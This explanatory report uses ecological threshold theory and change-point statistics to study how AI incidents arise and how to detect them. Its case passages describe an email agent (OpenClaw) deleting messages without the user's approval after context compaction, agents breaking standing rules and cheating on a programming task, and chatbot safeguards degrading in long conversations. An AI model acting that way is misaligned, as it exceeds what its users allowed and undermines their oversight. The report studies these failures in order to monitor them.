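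For commercial chatbots the evidence is indirect, since outsiders can't read their internal vectors. Johnson and Huo cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content. Tipping could explain a high rate of harmful answers, but so could many other things. Johnson and Huo have shown that an internal jump can occur in a language model, but nobody has traced a documented incident to one.

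### Whether abilities appear abruptly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. If abilities arrived this suddenly, developers could not foresee them by studying smaller models.

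*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will score 0.1%. At 90% per token it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. The score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 curve became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

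Those models are long out of date, and the dispute has narrowed. Most researchers accept that strict scoring creates many apparent jumps, but it does not seem to create all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general prediction error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that giving smaller models extra training on a task could reveal roughly when larger ones would master it, though only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power. It is still unclear how far ahead developers can forecast a particular ability.

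The choice of score also matters for incidents, because a sudden break is by definition a break in something measured. A jump in a strict score still matters. If an AI agent has to complete ten steps correctly to issue a refund, the customer gets the refund only when all ten succeed, which is what an all-or-nothing score measures. Operators also receive new abilities in discrete releases, so even smooth progress reaches them as a series of steps from outside. An operator who keeps both a strict score and a partial-credit score can at least see whether the partial-credit score was changing gradually before the strict score jumped.

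### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Some suspected the company of lowering quality to save money. Anthropic denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and attributed the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how traffic was shared among servers misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who had reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

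The second fault began on August 25. A faulty configuration occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third came when engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens. They removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it was added for, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. That fault sometimes excluded the most probable token, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

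Anthropic had expected the same quality on every type of hardware. Its evaluations showed nothing wrong, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early complaints looked like normal variation. When complaints surged on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

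At the end of August, "sudden break" would have been the right main label for this incident, because quality had dropped and nobody knew why. The post-mortem later traced the faults to deliberate changes, so under the sorting rule the incident is now an intervention surprise, with sudden break as a contributing label. Other sudden breaks may be reclassified too once somebody investigates them, in which case the category partly reflects how much investigators know.

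### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency attributed the rise largely to attackers combining widely available hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

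In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI tools would very probably give more attackers the means to break into systems. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, warned of a transformation within months. On November 3 the head of the NCSC predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered software weaknesses. Three weeks later the NCSC said a rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. Officials had therefore predicted the direction and rough timing of the change, so it was hardly a surprise to them, although they recognised it only when it was well under way. It may have surprised many of the organisations attacked, but few of them have published what they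 expected.

The kind of break is also uncertain. If the release of a popular hacking tool caused the rise, it was an outside step. If attacks had been growing all year and then began to grow faster, it was a trend break. If the cost of an attack fell smoothly until attacks became worthwhile for many more criminals, it was an internal jump. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, so AI-assisted misuse existed before the rise. The NCSC's statement that attacks have risen since September is consistent with all three kinds of break. "Sudden break" is a reasonable main label because there was a marked rise and the record doesn't show which kind it was.

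### Detecting a break with CUSUM

Change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for deciding whether a series of measurements has changed, is suited to monitoring for sudden breaks. The British statistician E. S. Page published one of the best-known methods, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954. Factories have long used it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

The user first needs the measurement's normal average and its standard deviation, which describes how much it usually varies. For each new observation, z is the distance from the normal average in standard deviations. The running sum S then follows the rule

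new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is normally half the size of the shift one wants to detect. It keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and the zero keeps a long good period from hiding a later bad one. A second sum, with the signs reversed, watches for falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checks the same number of chatbot answers every day and normally finds 20 wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 4. A fault then raises the average to 24, a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum might develop like this:

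| Day after the fault | Wrong answers | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 28 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 26 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 19 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 26 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 23 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 27 | 1.75 | 5.50 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming. The ten-day delay is typical, since these CUSUM settings detect a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations on average, according to the tables in Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control*. If nothing has changed, the two-sided version gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations. A simpler rule that sounds an alarm whenever one observation is three standard deviations from normal would take about 44 observations to catch the same shift and would give a false alarm about once in 370.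 Lowering h to 4 shortens the CUSUM delay to about 8 observations but increases false alarms to one in every 168.

One false alarm per 465 observations is about one every fifteen months for a single daily measurement, but one every four or five days for a company that tracks a hundred independent measurements. The figures also assume that observations are independent, which is doubtful for chatbots. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change-point detection for deployed models but points out that each interaction can depend on earlier ones, because users adapt and tools feed results back. Xie suggests monitoring measures such as error rates for particular groups, corrections by users and how often a model refuses requests.

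CUSUM would probably have missed the start of the Claude incident if Anthropic had applied it to average quality. Suppose staff graded 1,000 answers a day, 5% were normally wrong, and misrouting raised this to 35% for the requests it affected. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, staff would see two or three extra wrong answers a day, about a third of a standard deviation. CUSUM would need around eleven weeks to detect this, and the fault stayed at that level for less than four weeks. With 16% misrouted, staff would see 48 extra wrong answers a day, enough for an alarm on the first day. By then, however, users were already complaining in large numbers, and staff needed to find the cause.

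A measurement closer to the fault would have worked much better. The share of short requests that reached long-input servers should have been close to zero, so 0.8% would have stood out almost at once, and the alarm would have pointed to the routing. A count of unexpected Thai or Chinese characters would have exposed the second fault in the same way. The third, which came and went with unrelated conditions, would have been harder to catch. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal checks still missed three later faults in Claude Code.

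For the autumn attacks, CUSUM would have worked best on daily counts. In an invented example, a regulator normally receives 6 reports of data breaches a day, with a standard deviation of 4. If the average jumps to 20, each day adds about 3 to the sum, and the alarm sounds on the second day. Weekly counts of major incidents are much less sensitive. In the spring the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Random counts that average four have a standard deviation of two, so CUSUM would need about ten weeks to detect a rise to six a week. An increase that began in early September might not have shown up in that series until mid-November. To detect a trend break, analysts would first subtract the old trend and then apply CUSUM to what remained.

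Some newer methods limit false alarms more strictly. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sounds an alarm when a model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance. It combines a few cases labelled by people with many labelled by another model, and corrects for that second model's mistakes. The user can cap the probability that it will ever give a false alarm, which CUSUM cannot offer. But an average since deployment reacts slowly to late faults. If a fault adds five percentage points of error after 100 good days and the tolerance is one point, the average takes 25 days to rise by one point, even with perfect measurements.

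None of these methods predicts a break. They accumulate evidence that measurements have already changed, and the measurements show no sign of an outside step before it happens. Whether some internal jumps give warning is a question for early-warning statistics. The language model that tips after three good outputs is an extreme case, since a monitor that reads only the output can detect no fault until the fourth. Johnson and Huo propose calculating the tipping point from the model's internal vectors. This could give advance warning, but only to someone who has access to those vectors and has already defined good and bad output.

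## Slow changes that use up a safety margin

When a surprise comes from a slow change, an operator can in principle act before it happens by measuring the changing condition while the service still works normally. But it is hard to know which condition matters and how far it can safely change.

Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, illustrate the danger with a raft. If people hang more and more weight below it, the raft sinks gradually and visibly. If they pile the weight on top, the raft floats almost as before, but its passengers can move less and less without tipping it. Eventually it flips wherever they stand. Ludwig and colleagues call this sudden failure a "hard loss of stability".

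### The lake equation

Ecologists often describe a shallow lake with one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

*Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) credits the foundational model of this kind to Stephen Carpenter and colleagues, who published it in 1999. Here x is the phosphorus in the water, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The term a is the inflow from the fields, and b is the rate at which the water loses phosphorus, either downstream or to the bottom. The last term is phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. The quantities are scaled, so they have no units.

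The mud releases very little while the lake is clear (about 0.01 when x is 0.1). As x rises, the release grows steeply, reaches half its maximum at x = 1 and then levels off. In the steep part, more phosphorus in the water causes the mud to release more. Algae increase and decrease with the phosphorus, so x stands for what people watch. The inflow a is the slow variable. This simple version doesn't track the stock of phosphorus in the mud separately.

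The lake is at rest when inflow and release together equal the loss. With b = 0.52 and a slowly rising inflow, the equation gives these values:

| Inflow a | x in the clear lake | x above which the lake turns turbid | Sudden load the clear lake can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.073 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

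The last column shows the safety margin. As the inflow a rises from 0.04 to 0.07, the lake loses about 70% of this margin, but x rises by only 0.14, which an angler would see as slightly greener water. When a passes about 0.0735, the clear state disappears and x climbs from about 0.31 to about 1.44.

If the farmers then cut the inflow back to 0.07, the lake stays turbid, with x at about 1.42. It clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.02, little more than a quarter of the level at which it collapsed. Because of this hysteresis, the lake can be either clear or turbid at any inflow between 0.02 and 0.0735, depending on its history.

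The collapse can also take a long time. If the inflow rises from 0.07 to 0.075 and stays there, x takes nearly 100 units of time to reach 1, about fifty times as long as phosphorus stays in the water on average. For much of that time the lake still looks fairly clear, although it no longer has a stable clear state at that inflow. If the farmers restore the old inflow before x passes 0.40, the lake recovers, and people may never learn how close it came to collapsing.

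All of this depends on the loss rate, b. If b is above about 0.65, x doesn't jump, and it rises and falls along the same path. If b is below 0.5, even cutting the inflow to zero won't clear a turbid lake. So a feedback creates a threshold only if it is strong compared with the losses.

### Whether real ecosystems have such thresholds

The equation is convincing, and ecologists long expected to find the same pattern almost everywhere. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for it in 36 sets of field-study results covering 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If ecosystems often cross thresholds, their responses should become more varied beyond a certain level of pressure, or fall into two separate groups.

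Responses changed with the strength of the pressure in 23 of the 36 sets. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight sets, but only three of those fitted a threshold, and responses did not split into two groups in any of the 36. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to manage nature by finding safe limits in data. However, moderate random variation was enough to hide the thresholds they built into simulations. Their result is therefore better evidence that thresholds are hard to find than that they are rare.

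In a 2021 reply, Steven Lade and three colleagues argued that pooling many sites whose thresholds lie in different places makes all the thresholds harder to detect, and can't overturn the evidence from individual ecosystems that researchers have studied closely. They added that people can make use of a threshold without knowing where it is. In behavioural experiments, knowing that a threshold existed was enough to make people who shared a resource stay away from it.

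A second challenge concerned shallow lakes themselves. In 2023 Thomas Davidson and colleagues examined 2,986 summer measurements from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America. They plotted nutrients against chlorophyll, the pigment scientists use to measure algae. In any single year the points are scattered, which could hide two states. If lakes have two states, averaging each lake's measurements over several years should separate the clear lakes from the turbid ones, as it did in simulated two-state lakes. In the real lakes, averaging instead pulled the points towards a single line. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll.

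In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Graeber, one of the researchers, limited the conclusion to temperate lakes. The resulting advice was to keep reducing nutrients, because adding predatory fish does not stabilise a lake for long.

Ecologists continue to disagree about whether lakes have more than one stable state. According to *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026), some attribute apparent regime shifts in lakes to outside disturbances or to long-lasting temporary states, while others point to lakes that recovered along a different path after nutrient inputs fell. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) still counts shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for two stable states, but notes that a lake's depth, circulation and variety of habitats affect whether it has them.

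A delay can look like hysteresis. Davidson and colleagues cite studies in which fish and plants took 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. After five years, a lake with a delay looks the same as a lake with hysteresis, but only the lake with a delay will eventually clear at the old nutrient inflow. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists five requirements for a true critical transition: an abrupt shift, a feedback that drives it, a gradual change in the underlying condition, two separate groups of values, and hysteresis.

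Few AI incidents have enough data to check all five, but for each case below we can at least ask what the slow variable was, whether anyone found a threshold, and whether reversing the change restored the old behaviour.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in distress published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

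The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, had just sued OpenAI. Their lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. Even if that total is accurate, we can't tell from it whether the replies became worse as the conversations went on, so it isn't enough to call this a slow change. OpenAI's statement is better evidence, since the company had the data and little reason to invent the weakness.

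Conversation length is the obvious slow variable, but it may be a proxy for the share of harmful content so far, which Johnson and Huo found to be the better predictor. Nobody appears to have published failure rates by conversation length that show a threshold. OpenAI's wording suggests a gradual weakening. A researcher could test this by sending the same risky message after 10, 100 and 1,000 harmless ones.

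Reversal is simpler because a conversation doesn't alter the model's parameters. A new conversation with no stored memory of the old one returns the model to exactly where it started. The model therefore has no hysteresis, although the user doesn't start afresh.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced safety updates for risks that emerge over time. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, OpenAI reported that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These gains are encouraging, but the percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain or whether they still cluster in the longest conversations.

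### Agents that lose an instruction

An AI agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model then works from the summary and no longer has access to anything the summary leaves out. A single task may go through many compactions.

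In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told other users her instruction was lost during compaction.

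The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents this diagnosis as Yue's own. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wasn't sure she had found them all. The records differ on the damage. The database entry describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were lost.

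Experiments make the diagnosis plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 sessions in which an agent reviewed an inbox under an instruction like Yue's. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

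Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on tasks with a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company". None broke the rule while the full history was visible, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. To check whether the cause was the loss of the rule or the length of the session, Chen gave one model a long history that still included the rule, and the model never broke it. Given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the summary, violations returned to zero.

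The slow variable in these cases is the amount of text in the session, and the limit that triggers compaction is a kind of threshold. However, a programmer chose that limit, its value is known, and crossing it makes a loss possible but not certain. The loss itself varies by degree. When Chen shortened the permitted summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. An average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The losses accumulated over many compactions because each summary draws on the one before it, so a missing rule stays missing unless somebody restates it.

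Restating the instruction doesn't always restore the old behaviour completely. It did in Chen's test, but in the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction straight after compaction and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. This is probably because the summary had changed more than the rule. In one session, it had turned the task of suggesting deletions into one of deleting promotional emails and spam, which conflicted with the repeated instruction. This looks a little like hysteresis, but the researchers would need to correct the task description as well before concluding that the agent's old state is hard to recover.

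Lost rules also don't explain every violation. Agents in the programming task started to cheat before their first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include it in a summary, so cheating could contribute to the loss of rules.

Under the sorting rule, the inbox incident is a slow change because the session grew until the software compacted it, and an observer could have measured the session's length throughout. This label is provisional without the agent's logs.

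### Doctors who get used to assistance

Staff who can do a job without an AI system can also be a safety margin. If they lose that skill, a system failure that would have been an inconvenience becomes much more serious.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

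The drop is large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study did not randomize doctors' exposure to AI, and the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI, which would be easier to reverse.

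The slow variable is presumably unaided skill, which the study measured only twice. Two measurements can establish a decline but can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop at a threshold. The centres did not permanently withdraw the AI and measure whether detection recovered, so it is also unknown whether the decline can be reversed. Since the decline, if real, followed the deliberate introduction of a tool, the sorting rule classifies it as an intervention surprise, with slow change as a contributing label.

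### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is an older case with a much longer record. From 2008, Google used people's searches to estimate the number of flu-like illnesses in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures about two weeks later, so a good estimate would have given hospitals earlier warning. Google's engineers had chosen 45 search terms from 50 million candidates because they matched past flu figures best.

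Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. Google revised it, but it later began to overestimate flu activity. In a 2014 article in *Science*, David Lazer and colleagues reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, its estimate was about double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

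Here the slow variable was the relationship between searching and being ill. News coverage prompted healthy people to search for flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which would have increased flu searches without any increase in illness. Lazer and colleagues considered such changes a likely cause of the errors but could not prove it from outside the company. The errors persisted from week to week and grew in some seasons, with no sign of two states or a threshold. Google could not reverse the change, because it couldn't return its users to their 2008 habits. It could only refit the model, which it did more than once.

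The main label is a slow change, with intervention surprise as a contributing label because Google changed its own product. Unlike the other cases, this one was visible in the ordinary error figures. Anyone could compare each estimate with the CDC's number two weeks later, and a long run of errors in the same direction should have been easy to notice. Lazer and colleagues found that even a simple projection from the CDC's old figures was more accurate than Google's estimates.

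### Measuring the slow variable directly

Most operators watch a dashboard of errors, complaints and completed tasks. These are fast variables, like the algae, and they can look fine for several reasons while a safety margin shrinks.

Averaging would have hidden the early misrouting of Claude's requests, and it can also hide failures in long conversations. If 1% of conversations are very long and their failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, the overall rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. A dashboard may also track the wrong thing. In the study by Salle and colleagues, two of the models scored about the same on their tasks however often the software compacted their history. An agent can reread its files to recover its progress, but the rules about how to work exist only in the conversation. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries dropped about 6% of the requirements on what to build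 but about 36% of the instructions on how to work.

A system can drop or misroute information while every part of it reports success, as Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*. They propose statistics that track how strongly each message shapes the next, but they have not yet tested whether these would detect a real fault in time. In a clinic, the detection rate with AI switched on does not measure how well the doctors could do without it.

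The alternative is to measure the slow variable itself and to decide beforehand what level will trigger action. The limits in this table are only examples:

| Slow variable | What to record | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Unsafe replies to the same test messages after 10, 100 and 1,000 turns | No conversation longer than the longest one tested |
| Retained instructions | Which of the user's rules are present after each compaction | The agent stops if a rule about irreversible actions is missing |
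| Unaided human performance | Results in a regular sample of cases without AI | Refresher training after a fall of 6 percentage points |
| Input drift | Difference between current inputs and those used to build or test the system | A review when a drift score passes 0.1 |

A limit of this kind is useful even if there is no threshold. If harm rises smoothly with conversation length, an operator still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. If there is a hidden threshold, the limit may keep the system away from it. Setting the limit in advance matters because each further step will seem harmless. A lake manager who waits for visible trouble will permit an inflow of 0.06 because 0.05 did no harm, and then 0.07.

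AI developers can test for thresholds more freely than ecologists can. They can run a copy of an agent through a thousand long sessions with a fake inbox and see where it fails, whereas Ludwig and colleagues wrote that deliberately pushing the Baltic Sea over a threshold, to find out whether it has one, would be unthinkable. Such tests may still miss problems. In July 2026 OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured, in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company noticed the behaviour because it had restricted the model to limited, monitored internal use. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

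Retained instructions are probably the easiest of the four to monitor. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each of the user's standing instructions into a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions, while summaries alone kept an average of 17%. A check for missing rules would very likely have helped Yue if the agent had to pass it before touching any email. It would not have stopped the agents that cheated while the rules were still in their context.

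Unaided performance is slower and harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a clinic would need about 800 examinations without AI in each period. The four Polish centres together had roughly that many. A single doctor would take years to do that many, so a clinic can monitor its staff as a group but will struggle to tell which doctors are losing skill. If the AI really does help doctors find more growths, they will also miss some in the patients they examine without it.

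For input drift, banks have long used a measure called the population stability index. It sorts inputs into categories and adds up, over all of them,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. By a common rule of thumb, a total above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 is a large change. In the invented example of the bus company, the share of outdated documents rose from 2% to 15%, which gives an index of 0.28. If the rise was steady, the index passed 0.1 when the share was nearly 9%, about a year before the update that caused the false promises.

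The index compares only a system's inputs. For Google Flu Trends, it would have detected a growing number of flu searches, but not whether illness or worry had increased. Google needed the CDC's figures to tell the difference. When the relationship between input and outcome drifts, an operator has to keep collecting some true outcomes, even if they arrive late.

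## Early-warning statistics and their limits

To measure a slow variable, an operator has to know which one matters. Early-warning statistics are supposed to work without that knowledge. Analysts calculate them from the fast variable alone, such as the daily amount of algae in a lake, and look for changes in how it fluctuates.

### Critical slowing down

As the valley around a ball becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a small push. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea to the physics of magnets.

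Suppose a small disturbance moves a system away from rest. If nothing else happens, the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is time and λ is the recovery rate. For the lake equation,

λ = b − 2x/(1 + x²)²

Here b is the loss rate, as before, and the second term is the extra phosphorus that the mud releases when x rises slightly. As phosphorus builds up in the lake, this release offsets more of the loss, and λ reaches zero at the threshold.

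Wind, rain and temperature disturb a real lake all the time, so nobody has to push it. If these disturbances are random and have a constant strength σ, then

lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next one, taken a time Δt later. When recovery is slow, each measurement resembles the one before it, and the effects of disturbances pile up before they can fade. Both statistics therefore rise as λ falls. For the lake with b = 0.52 and one measurement per unit of time, the formulas give these values:

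| Inflow a | Recovery rate λ | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance compared with a = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.34 | 2.1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 3.5 |
| 0.073 | 0.035 | 20 | 0.97 | 9.6 |

Between inflows of 0.04 and 0.07, the variance grows three and a half times, but much of the increase comes late. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) reports that variance near a threshold of this kind is proportional to the inverse square root of the remaining distance, so it doubles only when that distance falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

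Autocorrelation also depends on the interval between measurements. *Time scale of resilience loss* points out that adjacent observations could be a century or a second apart. If someone measures this lake every 0.1 units of time, the autocorrelation rises only from 0.97 to 0.99 as the inflow goes from 0.04 to 0.07. If they measure it every 10 units, the autocorrelation rises from 0.03 to 0.38, which looks harmless to anyone waiting for a value close to 1.

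### Experiments on whole lakes

Ecologists have tested the theory by pushing real lakes towards a different state. In the experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added 42 largemouth bass to the 39 adults in a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish, and left a nearby lake alone as a reference. The bass and their offspring ate some of the small fish and drove others into shelter, so larger grazing animals became more common in the plankton. By late summer 2010, the third year, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

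The researchers calculated the statistics from daily chlorophyll measurements over the preceding 28 days. Variance was high in the manipulated lake for most of the 2009 season and early in the 2010 season, and the recovery rate stayed close to zero for weeks at a time. Carpenter and colleagues describe this as a warning more than a year before the transition was complete. But the food web was already changing when the signals appeared, so they may have reflected the transition as much as predicted it.

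Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that they had created "ideal conditions". They changed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a reference lake with the same weather. They warn that the signals may fail if something forces a system across a threshold too fast, if measurements are poor, or if several nonlinear processes interact.

A later trial tested whether a warning could come early enough to act on. In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and other researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake until the statistics reached values they had chosen beforehand. They also monitored two other lakes, one enriched throughout and one left alone. After they stopped enriching the first lake, its algal pigments fell rapidly and it came to resemble the unenriched lake, while the continuously enriched lake had a large bloom. Pace told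 Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is the best evidence that the statistics can be useful, but it comes from a single intervention by people who could stop the nutrient supply immediately. The manager of a lake with decades of phosphorus in its mud cannot do that. Pace said it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

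The length of the warning also varies widely. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* covers six enrichments, five of which produced a bloom. At least one statistic gave a warning before each bloom, between 1 and 57 days ahead. One day is too short for most interventions. Accepting a warning from any one of several statistics makes it easier to catch every bloom, but it also increases false alarms.

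### Records from nine lakes

The results are much worse in ordinary monitoring records. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long-term plankton records from nine lakes in several countries. They treated the plant-like and animal plankton of each lake separately, which gave 18 cases, and found four critical transitions, meaning abrupt shifts with two groups of values and signs of hysteresis. Some of the other records also contained abrupt changes, but of kinds that critical slowing down does not always precede.

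O'Brien and colleagues tested the statistics on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The best group of methods combined several kinds of plankton and used all the data up to each date. It classified 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series correctly, but the uncertainty range for even the yearly figure included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Statistics calculated from one kind of plankton over a moving window correctly classified only 29% of yearly series. The researchers had chosen the methods of removing trends and seasonal patterns that gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions, so a manager who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

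The test is somewhat harsh because it applied the same statistics to every kind of plankton, and some species show critical slowing down much more clearly than others. Someone who knew the lake well might choose better species to test, but the statistics were supposed to work without that knowledge.

### False alarms and the prosecutor's fallacy

Variance depends on both σ and λ, so it can rise even if the lake is no closer to its threshold. If the weather becomes more changeable and σ doubles, the variance quadruples, which is a larger increase than in the lake example as the inflow grows from 0.04 to 0.07. Autocorrelation is a useful check because it does not depend on σ, but it also rises if the disturbances last longer, as when single hot days become hot weeks.

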